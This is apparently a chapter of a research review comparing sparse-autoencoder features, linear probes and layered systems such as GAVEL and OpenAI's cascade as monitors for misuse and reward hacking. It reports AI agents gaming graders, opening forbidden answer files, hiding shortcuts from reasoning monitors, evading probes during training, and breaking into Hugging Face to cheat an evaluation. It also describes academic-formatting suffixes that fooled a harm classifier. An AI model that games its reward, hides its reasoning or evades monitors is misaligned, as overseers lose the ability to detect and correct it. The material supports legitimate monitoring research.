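The first results were mildly encouraging for sparse features. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train classifiers on features and on raw activations to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. On synthetic test prompts, features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better, but on the "human" test set raw activations were slightly ahead for Claude 3 Sonnet. Features had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encodings, where their AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

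That advantage may partly reflect a weak baseline. The feature classifier did best when it used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and Bricken and colleagues did the same with the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that taking the highest value makes little sense for raw activations, whose individual units have no special meaning, and they found that it works poorly.

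Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary kinds and then from the same five plus feature classifiers. With plenty of data, a feature classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding feature classifiers slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also gave no overall benefit when there were few examples or when one class was rare. In a direct comparison on training data with wrong labels, feature classifiers again did no better than a plain probe.

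The choice of baseline mattered here too. Feature classifiers beat plain probes on 2.2% of tasks when both read only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the feature classifiers could read the whole prompt, but fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also do so, using attention.

Their results on translation were the opposite of Anthropic's. A feature for "living room" detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 in French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Anthropic's classifier could combine many features, and perhaps enough of them responded to biology in any language. A monitor with a threshold on one feature would have no others to use when that feature didn't fire.

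Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied how to detect harmful intent in prompts that use unfamiliar jailbreaks, a task on which they expected features to do well. They trained on about 4,000 prompts for Gemma 2 9B and tested on 3,850 from other sources, some with jailbreaks that the training data lacked. They also made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to repeat the text in capitals.

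A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data well. Classifiers with about 20 features could, but they performed noticeably worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the reason is that the autoencoder loses relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the reconstruction x′ instead of x, its AUROC dropped by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A developer testing only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss. Bricken and colleagues had found a related problem, in that a classifier that used only the reconstruction error did about as well as one that used the features. Google DeepMind's team deprioritized sparse autoencoders after this and similar results elsewhere.

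Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such tests don't measure how good an autoencoder is. Even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not help a classifier, because "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts rather than a simple combination of a few. Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that a large gap still counts against the method, since detecting harmful intent is a task people care about. The objection matters for research into how models work, but someone choosing a monitor needs to know which one catches more harm, and the plain probe caught more on this task.

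### Personal data at Rakuten

The main result in the other direction comes from a working product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector of personal information in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. A separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B processes the messages, and an autoencoder turns its activations into 32,768 features. A classifier then uses the features to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

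For privacy reasons, the developers trained the detector only on synthetic messages, in English and Japanese. On real messages, the classifier using sparse features found more of the personal information than probes on raw activations did, including attention probes. Rakuten deployed the feature classifier, which had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96%. The same Llama model scored 51% when simply asked to find the information. The gap between these scores shows the value of reading activations, but not of sparse features in particular.

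Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, was surprised by the result and suggests several explanations. The change from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the changes in earlier studies. The autoencoder was relatively small, with 8 features per activation where earlier work mostly used 32, so it may have split concepts less finely. Much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support, and features had no advantage on English text alone.

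The task may also matter. A phone number is much more definite than harmful intent, and Smith and colleagues note that features do better when one of them closely matches the target. Even on this more definite task, a smaller language model fine-tuned for it did as well as the feature classifier at finding each item's exact boundaries, and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire's case for features is partly practical, since a company that already runs the Llama model can add a new detector without retraining the others.

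### GAVEL's rules

An autoencoder may never learn the concepts a safety policy needs. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, therefore choose the concepts themselves and train a detector for them. They call these units cognitive elements. Each is a small piece of behaviour or subject matter, such as making a threat, telling someone to click a link, or discussing payment tools. The prototype has 23 of them, and the detector learns them as follows:

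1. GPT-4.1 writes about 300 short texts that illustrate each element.
2. The monitored model revises each text under an instruction to think about that element, while the system records activations from its attention layers.
3. A small neural network learns to recognise all 23 elements from these activations.

In use, the network reads the activations as the model writes. An element usually counts as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation so far. Rules then combine the elements. The one for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information or clicking malicious links, is

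> create content AND (click/enter OR provide/give OR personal information)

The rule fires if a user asks for a text message telling a bank's customers to click a link, because the model is creating content and directing someone to click. It should not fire on a general explanation of how phishing works, as long as the model isn't drafting a message.

Combining elements with AND lowers recall somewhat but produces far fewer false alarms. Suppose the network detects each of two elements 95% of the time, wrongly reports each 5% of the time, and makes these errors independently. A rule that requires both will catch about 90% of true cases, but will raise a false alarm only 0.25% of the time when neither element is present.

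Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on Mistral 7B with nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each kind, they used 100 harmful test conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that the monitor lets through.

| Monitor | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate |
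|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 96% | under 1% |
| Activation classifier for each kind of misuse | 0.97 | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, which reads text | 0.87 | 93% | 3% |

GAVEL's figures imply an average recall of about 92%. The activation classifier, the closest thing here to a plain probe, raised most of its false alarms on a few subjects. It flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none.

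GAVEL did less well on ordinary chat. It flagged 0.8% of conversations from one public collection but 8.8% from another, UltraChat, probably because its rules are too broad. A newsletter with a sign-up link satisfies the phishing rule, and a school essay on voting systems satisfies the rule for election propaganda, which is "create content AND electoral politics". A better detector would not fix this, because the elements really are present. With that many false alarms, these rules could serve as the first stage of a cascade but could not be used on their own to refuse requests.

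The main results may also overstate GAVEL's performance because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations. But GAVEL also had high recall on other data. Using elements and rules that an AI tool generated, it caught 97% of examples in a set of politically risky text and about 94% in a set of hate speech. After training in English, it kept most of its recall in Spanish and Mandarin. When Rozenfeld and colleagues buried harmful material in harmless chat, GPT-4's recall as a text-reading judge fell as low as 12% for one kind of misuse, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% for every kind. They leave attacks designed to cause harm without activating the elements for future work.

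### Flagging without examples of harm

GAVEL still needs someone to think of each danger in advance. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, try to avoid this by learning what safe activity looks like and flagging anything unusual. Related safe inputs tend to share the same active features, so a detector can compare a new input with its closest relatives on a limited set of features. The simpler of their two methods works like this:

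1. Run the model on about 206,000 safe examples and compute the features at the last token of each answer.
2. Group examples with similar features into clusters, and calculate the average value μ of each feature in each cluster.
3. Keep only the features that fire most often across all the safe examples.
4. For a new input, find the nearest cluster and add up the differences from its averages:

score = |z₁ − μ₁| + |z₂ − μ₂| + … over the features kept

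Suppose a cluster of recipes has averages of 4, 2 and 0 on three features. Another recipe with values of 3, 2 and 0 scores 1. An input with values of 0, 1 and 5 scores 10, so a monitor with a threshold of 6 flags it.

The third step would probably discard a feature for nerve agents, because it would rarely fire on safe text. The monitor instead detects harm through unusual values of common features, so its alarm may give little indication of what the danger is. The other method learns a separate set of features for each cluster, adjusts the autoencoder slightly, and uses the reconstruction error as the score. This error measures the part of the activations that an ordinary feature monitor ignores.

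Chen and colleagues tested six models on requests for harmful content, toxic language and jailbreaks. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 5%. The Gaussian mixture is a standard statistical method that also learns only from safe examples, but it uses raw activations. The linear probe was trained on labelled examples of harm.

| Model | Distance to cluster | Reconstruction error | Gaussian mixture | Linear probe |
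|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 69% | 66% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 45% | 38% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 64% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 54% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 64% | 62% | 94% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 29% | 36% | 34% | 88% |

Catching more than half of the harm on most models without having seen any is a real achievement, but sparse features contribute little to this result. The better feature method averages 57%, and the Gaussian mixture, which doesn't use them, averages 56%. Features did help a simpler clustering method, raising its average AUROC on the five larger models from 0.69 to 0.81. The linear probe does much better than all of these methods, at 93%, but the comparison favours it because the unsupervised methods are meant to catch harms for which no labels exist.

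These methods can't distinguish unusual inputs from dangerous ones. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that the safe examples lacked, false-positive rates on the new text ranged from 12% to 92%. For three of the six models, the cluster method did worse than guessing because it tended to score harmless inputs as more suspicious than harmful ones. Adjusting the scores in each cluster, using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, cut false-positive rates to at most 4.1% and raised the AUROC of both feature methods to at least 0.96, slightly above the supervised probe's on the same test. But this correction reintroduces the need for labels, and another unfamiliar kind of harmless text could cause the same problem.

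Chen and colleagues also prove that learning the safe pattern doesn't require an impossible amount of data. To identify the most frequent features with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ (8/γ²) × log(4d/δ)

safe examples, where d is the size of the dictionary and γ is the gap in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one dropped. With d = 16,384, γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 45,000 examples, and a dictionary ten times as large would need only about 7,400 more. The theorem says nothing about whether harmful inputs differ from safe ones, and an attacker can try to make them look alike.

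### Finding dangers nobody has listed

Most of these comparisons test whether a monitor can find examples of a given concept. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a position paper accepted at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to this task. The negative results for sparse autoencoders come from tasks that start with a known concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, while the successes come from tasks that search for unknown concepts, such as finding what makes people click on a headline. Many other methods can act on a known concept, but few can produce a list of candidates when nobody knows what to look for.

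In one example, researchers studied data that companies use to train models on human preferences. They looked for features that predicted which of two answers people had preferred and found, without having to suspect it beforehand, that people favoured toxic answers in some of the data.

Unreliable features also do less damage in discovery than in monitoring. If a "toxic" feature misses a third of toxic answers, a monitor that depends on it misses them too. A researcher who uses the feature to form a hypothesis can then test that hypothesis without it, by having people or a language model label the answers directly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important, and that features may yet prove useful for those too.

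This suggests using autoencoders to help people find new dangers, and plain probes to monitor for them afterwards. Suppose users report a few hundred conversations in which an agent caused damage. Engineers could look for features that are more common in those conversations than in ordinary ones, read the conversations to check whether the pattern is real, collect more examples, and train a probe to detect the pattern.

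Searching sparse features after an incident can shorten the time to a working monitor, but it wouldn't stop the first incident. A feature can fire on a danger nobody foresaw without causing an alarm, because nobody has set a threshold for it. The search also needs something to compare, such as reported and ordinary conversations, and a backdoor that has never been triggered provides no examples for that comparison.

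Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unforeseen problems, and expects more from cases where labelled data can't separate two explanations of the same behaviour. For example, a model's answers might depend on what it represents as true, or on what it represents the user as believing. Whenever the user is right, the answers are the same, so a probe trained on those cases could learn either. Someone who recognised the features the probe relied on could remove the wrong ones. Marks and colleagues used this approach to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without data that isolated gender. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

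### What readable alarms add

Readable features have been most useful for finding mistakes in the monitor's own training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a question-mark feature separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing the data also helped the plain probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults using features, then found the same ones by running a plain probe over a large body of text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say that features made this much easier in practice, and that the plain method might miss a fault that was only the second or third strongest influence on the probe.

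Readable features can also show a reviewer the reason for each alarm. Bricken and colleagues built a small decision tree from three features, which respond to dangerous pathogens, to turning something into an aerosol, and to keeping a pathogen alive. If all three fire, a reviewer knows what to check, whereas a plain probe gives only a score. However, decision trees were less accurate than the ordinary classifiers.

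A sparse-feature monitor explains its flags through feature labels, so the explanations are only as good as the labels. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,758 safety-related features in Qwen2.5-3B, covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. To check the labels, an AI model predicted from each label alone which parts of a text would activate the feature. With the best of three labelling models, the average correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.33, so a typical label accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in its feature's activation. There is also a trade-off between readable features and accurate reconstruction. In one part of the model, the autoencoder with 200 features active at a time yielded 1,160 safety features, while the one with 2,000 active reconstructed the activations far better but yielded none.

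GAVEL's rules are easier to inspect than a list of features. People can see that the election rule would flag a school essay, and can change the rule without retraining anything. But the network that decides whether "electoral politics" is present is as opaque as any other probe, so it is easier to check the rule behind an alarm than to check whether the concepts that triggered it were present.

GAVEL's developers want organisations to share its rules, as security teams already share rules for detecting malware and break-ins, but attackers can read shared rules too. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* reports on plans to present the system at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, and describes it as still a research project. Anthropic's experiment shows how an attacker might exploit access to the rules. Bricken and colleagues found that their classifier treated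 a feature for academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. When they added requests for an abstract, keywords or journal references to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier rated nearly all of them harmless. The additions also fooled the plain probe, which had learned the same mistake from the same data. Suffixes based on the probe's own strongest weights, mostly polite thanks, had far less effect.

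## Probes for reward hacking, and models that adapt to them

Most of the monitors described so far are meant to catch misuse by a person, but reward hacking is misconduct by the model itself. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model reward-hacks when it gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted, for example by deleting a test that its code fails. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) cites an extreme case from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

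A second language model can look for cheating in an agent's actions and written reasoning, but the agent may not write down what it is doing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore now considers activation monitors more urgent.

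### Finding a direction for cheating

Goodfire built its probes from a difference of means, one of the simplest methods available. Engineers run the model on examples of cheating and of honest work, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

v = (average on cheating examples) − (average on honest examples)

score = v·x

In a layer with only two units, if the average activations are (3, 1) for cheating and (1, 1) for honest work, then v is (2, 0). The second unit doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups. New activations of (4, 5) score 8, while (1, 5) scores 2.

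The examples were simple, artificial pieces of code, so the direction could have reflected an incidental feature of them, such as cheating solutions being shorter. To check, Goodfire looked for the internet text that scored highest. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described a program for converting aerial photographs into maps, which used a nearly invisible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither is a programming exercise, so the direction seems to represent gaming a measure in general.

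However, both passages describe cheating without being cases of it. As with the lying features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a high score may only mean that the subject has come up, so an agent repairing a rigged test might score as high as one rigging it.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tried to separate cheating from declining to cheat. They used transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B in which a language model had labelled sentences of each kind. The directions for cheating and declining had a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, possibly because both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the model acts. To remove this overlap, they subtracted the declining direction from the cheating one. When they translated the result into words, the closest matches included "disguised" and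 "trick".

### How often models cheat, and what probes add

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks. The behaviour included recognising that the task was an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a memorised solution when told to solve the problem independently. Copying is clearly cheating, but reasoning about hidden tests is more ambiguous, so these rates don't show how often the models did something as serious as altering a grader.

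Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cheating that monitors reading the written reasoning missed, and that they worked well beyond the data used to build them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, give a more detailed comparison, based on 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. Their measure is how often a monitor scores a cheating attempt above an honest attempt at the same problem:

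| Monitor | Cheating ranked above honest work |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to judge the attempt | 78.5% |
| Simple classifier using 22 features of the finished files | 98.5% |
| Probe on activations | 98.7% |
| Probes and simple classifier combined | 99.7% |

The probe easily beat the prompted language model, but so did a classifier that uses no language model. The probe's main advantage is that it can give a score before the files are finished. Three quarters of the way through the agent's last turn, it ranked 94.9% of pairs correctly. The combined monitor caught 99% of cheating attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. These results may not carry over to ordinary use, because the prompt included an instruction to pass the tests "by any means necessary".

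Jiang and colleagues also found that how well a monitor works depends on which cheats are labelled in its training data. Developers might naturally label only successful cheats, since those earn undeserved rewards. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, activation monitors trained this way ranked cheating attempts above honest ones only 13% to 65% of the time. They often did worse than chance because their training data labelled failed cheats as harmless. Labelling every attempt as cheating raised the figures to between 96% and 99.8%.

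Even an accurate probe may not predict what an agent does next. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) used sparse-autoencoder features to monitor agents in a text-based game of household tasks, to which they had added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. For Qwen agents, flagging the riskiest 20% of steps caught 68% of the explicit cheating that followed, but only 19.7% of bad actions in general, no better than flagging steps at random. Giving the monitor the model's uncertainty and facts about its situation as well raised this to 30.6%, but lowered the share of explicit cheating it caught to 60%.

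The agent with the highest average cheating score was not the one that cheated most. An agent trained on a mixture of benign and cheating examples used the explicit cheats far more often than one trained only on cheating. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score marks a state in which the model may cheat if the environment gives it a way to.

### When cheating is common and when it is rare

Goodfire also offers monitoring as a product. In one set of figures from October 2026, its monitor on Kimi K3 caught about 93% of bad sessions and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones. In another set, it caught 94% of bad sessions and flagged 8.7% of harmless ones. These are Goodfire's figures for its own product, so they deserve more caution than results from an independent test.

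What such a monitor is worth depends heavily on how often the model cheats, and models differ enormously. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives results from the testing company Gray Swan, which found reward-hacking rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table applies the figures of 93% and 5.5% to a million sessions at each of these rates, and at a much lower one:

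| Share of sessions with cheating | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.8% | 584,040 | 43,960 | 20,460 | 97% |
| 0.8% | 7,440 | 560 | 54,560 | 12% |
| 0.01% | 93 | 7 | 54,995 | 0.2% |

When cheating is common, as in the top row, nearly every alarm is correct, but about 11% of the sessions without an alarm still involve cheating. When the rate is 0.8%, fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions without an alarm involve cheating, but most alarms are false. The difference between the two sets of figures for Goodfire's product also matters more when cheating is rare. Using the 94% and 8.7% figures lowers precision only from 97% to 95% in the top row, but from 12% to 8% in the middle row.

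If a model cheats in most of its attempts at a task, the task probably needs fixing. Goodfire suggests using probes to find faulty environments and impossible tasks before training continues. A few false alarms hardly affect the decision to fix a task. When cheating is rare, stopping every flagged session would mostly interrupt honest work, so the probe is better used as the first stage of a cascade.

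### Why training on the signal weakens it

Once developers can detect cheating, an obvious next step is to penalise it during training:

training reward = task reward − λ × monitor score

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a task reward of 1 for passing the tests, a monitor score between 0 and 1, and λ = 2, the possible results are:

| Behaviour | Monitor score | Training reward |
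|---|---|---|
| Passes honestly | 0 | 1 |
| Fails honestly | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and is caught | 1 | −1 |
| Cheats unnoticed | 0 | 1 |

A model that cheats undetected gets the same reward as one that solves the problem honestly, and on a hard problem cheating may be much easier. Training against the monitor can therefore lower its scores either by making the model more honest or by making the cheating harder to detect. Because both would reduce the number of alarms, a low alarm rate is much weaker evidence of little cheating after this training than before it.

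*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case of this effect. During a training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Google uses the incident to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The incident involved text, so it doesn't show that activation monitors fail in the same way.

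Activation monitors are not immune, though. Meek and colleagues advise against exposing them to training pressure because capable models can learn to escape them.

### Penalties that models learned to evade

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested how well monitors work as penalties. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, in three settings, each with a different way to cheat:

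- In programming problems, the model could replace the function that runs the tests.
- In medical conversations, it could agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis.
- In short biographies, it could gain points for detail by inventing facts.

Wong and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times, each time with the training data in a different order. One monitor was a probe trained on related data from outside the setting, of the type Google developed for Gemini. The other was a larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which judged the text of the answers. For the main tests, they set both monitors' thresholds to give a false-positive rate of 5%.

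On the programming problems, most runs still ended in reward hacking under either penalty. With the probe, the model solved slightly fewer problems honestly than it did before training.

Wong and colleagues then replaced the real monitors with artificial ones that gave the right answer except for errors added at random. Artificial monitors that were only 70% or 90% accurate worked as well as or better than real ones that were at least as accurate before training. A real monitor makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so the model can learn to exploit them during training, which it can't do with random errors.

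Their reward figures show how much this matters. Working code earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the figures fit a penalty of 3 points. The model could solve about 35% of the problems when cheating began to spread. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the average rewards were:

cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

trying honestly: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

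Honest work earns the model more reward on average than cheating. But if the model finds ways of cheating that the monitor misses, and the share of cheats caught drops below 75%, cheating earns more even if the false-positive rate stays the same. Training will then reinforce cheating.

The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first moved towards kinds of cheating that the probe had never detected well. After cheating had become common, the model's activations also changed, so the probe gave the same text a lower score than it would have given using the original model's activations. The second change is more worrying for anyone who relies on activations, because other tools that read them might also stop working without any sign in the text.

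A probe trained on cheating from the same programming problems did better. Wong and colleagues built one from the first three training runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, the model didn't learn to cheat and its activations didn't shift. In seven new runs, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its scores for the same text fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe had become less reliable even though the model's behaviour looked good.

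Weak penalties failed to stop the cheating. With the strongest penalties, the model ended up producing only wrong answers in 40% of runs, which lowered its monitor score at the expense of the task. Screening, which drops flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them, prevented the shift in activations, but the model could still learn the kinds of cheating that the probe missed.

Wong and colleagues used these findings to improve the monitors in the other two settings. They lowered the alarm thresholds and added easier problems, so that the model would earn more rewards honestly. They also switched to screening for the probe and to a more capable language model for the judge. The table shows how far cheating fell, in percentage points, compared with training without a monitor:

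| Setting | Simple probe | Improved probe | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | no reduction | 22.4 | 23.2 |
| Biographies | no reduction | 9 | 86.2 |

In the medical setting, this reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did badly on biographies because it caught only about 30% of the invented facts that emerged in training, compared with 68% of the cases in its own training data. Wong and colleagues stress that no method eliminated reward hacking without reducing performance, and they tested only one small model.

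### Penalties that held up better

Other experiments have been more encouraging. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B without a penalty, 82–91% of its passing solutions were cheats. When they used their probe as a strong penalty, that share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. The probe also remained accurate as the model changed.

Weak penalties were much less reliable. With λ = 0.5, a detected cheat still earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than the zero for an honest failure. At that setting, 81% of passes were cheats. With λ = 1, 30% of passes were cheats after 120 training steps, but the share fell to zero when training continued.

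In the Goodfire paper *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles whose answers were in a file that the prompt told it not to open. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalties based on the model's activations cut this to nearly zero, and the model eventually solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without looking. Counting these solutions as honest is generous, because the answer was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, and the model could have learned that pattern instead of solving the puzzles. But the effect carried over to chess puzzles that were not part of the training, where the ordinarily trained model opened a forbidden answer file in 99% of attempts and the penalised models did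 so in at most 0.4%.

Fel and colleagues then retested the original probe, which had previously had a balanced accuracy of 98%. When training used the probe's score only as a penalty on the reward, accuracy fell to between 87% and 90%. When training could also adjust the activations directly to lower the score, it fell to 57%, not much better than guessing. A new probe trained on the changed model reached 97% to 98% in every case, so the activations still contained the information, but the old probe detected it less accurately.

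Even in the better result, the error rate rose from 2% to at least 10%. The test also used transcripts that the model produced before training and ran them through the trained model. It therefore shows that the probe could still detect old ways of cheating, but not whether it would detect new ones.

It isn't clear why these penalties held up so much better than the simple ones in Wong and colleagues' programming experiment. Part of the reason may be that Jiang and colleagues trained their probe on many examples from the same kind of task. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the directions that worked for Fel and colleagues came from unrelated, artificial code. Opening a forbidden file is also a single definite action, which probably leaves the model fewer ways to disguise it than rigging a test does.

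A frozen copy of the original model can also do the scoring. Training can't change the copy's activations directly, but it can change the text that the copy reads. Fel and colleagues used this method to discourage harmful answers. Harmfulness fell sharply, but long training eventually produced moralising passages and repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless. Separate work on false statements, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, reports that a probe still worked as a monitor after being used as a training reward.

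### Keeping a probe out of training

The usual response is to train on one signal and keep a separate probe for monitoring. If the probe never affects the reward, the model isn't rewarded for evading it.

Jiang and colleagues have the most direct evidence that models adapt to monitors. They trained a model against a simple monitor based on which words appear in the code, and the model learned to evade it. The monitor scored 339 of 344 cheating solutions below 0.5, mostly because they no longer contained comments, and cheating returned, making up 46% of passing attempts in training. An activation probe not used in the training still flagged 96% of the cheats.

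Fel and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to avoid harmful answers. When the training signal came from a separate judge that read only the text, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.86 to 0.87, almost where it started. When training acted directly on activations through a probe, the original probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.52 in the versions they selected for comparison. However, the text judge reduced harmful answers much less than the best activation-based reward did.

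A monitor kept out of training can still fail if it shares the weaknesses of the one used in training. When Wong and colleagues' model learned to evade one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, fell by 30% to 34%. The activation probe in Jiang and colleagues' experiment probably kept working because it relied on different evidence from the word-based monitor. A second probe on the same activations might not have done so well.

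Developers can also act on a probe's output without training on it. Meek and colleagues use their cheating direction to limit the model's activations while it runs. If the score p along the direction exceeds a threshold τ, they subtract the excess:

new activations = old activations − (p − τ) × v

Here v has length 1, so a score of 7 with a threshold of 4 becomes 4, and activations that score below the threshold stay the same. Meek and colleagues report that this significantly reduced reward hacking without a comparable loss of ability. Because the model's weights don't change, it can't adapt to the probe.

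Some pressure toward low probe scores remains even if the probe is never part of the reward. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms is selecting for low scores, though much more weakly than training against the probe does. The same is true of a developer who keeps changing the training data until the alarms stop.

Researchers disagree about how strict the separation should be. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that some consider training on internal signals taboo because it risks losing the ability to monitor models. Thomas Fel replies that a recalibrated probe can detect a pattern again after it changes, as happened in his team's experiments. The models in those experiments were roughly 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

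Recalibration requires labelled examples of cheating. Fel and colleagues had plenty because they knew which transcripts showed the model opening the forbidden file. A developer whose newly trained model sets off almost no alarms would first have to find the cheating that the old probe missed, by using hidden tests or having people read the transcripts.

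## OpenAI's layered monitoring and where a monitor is placed

When one of OpenAI's monitors flags an attempt during training, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data. OpenAI still has to choose which activity to monitor and how quickly someone must respond. Both choices became urgent in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in began during evaluations that OpenAI ran without its misalignment monitors.

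OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system the company expanded afterwards. The system looks for misconduct by the models themselves, such as deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.

### Four layers

Like Anthropic's cascade, the system uses little computation on most traffic and more on suspicious cases. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describe the layers:

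- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI tunes for high recall at the expense of more false alarms.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, and another for behaviour worth studying.
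- Layer 3, which OpenAI uses for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The outside records are useful because an agent's transcript may be incomplete or misleading. If the transcript shows only local work but the network log records a connection to an external server, the investigator has evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

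People could not do this reading themselves. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the evidence and still had doubts about its reliability.

Traffic from reinforcement learning of frontier models and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the activation probes in Layer 0 and goes straight to the language model. OpenAI therefore doesn't depend on the probes for some of its most sensitive traffic, and accepts the extra computation.

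However, the later layers depend heavily on what the agent writes. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely on reading their models' reasoning and consider this evidence fragile. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some of OpenAI's tests. If that trend continues, activation probes will become more important.

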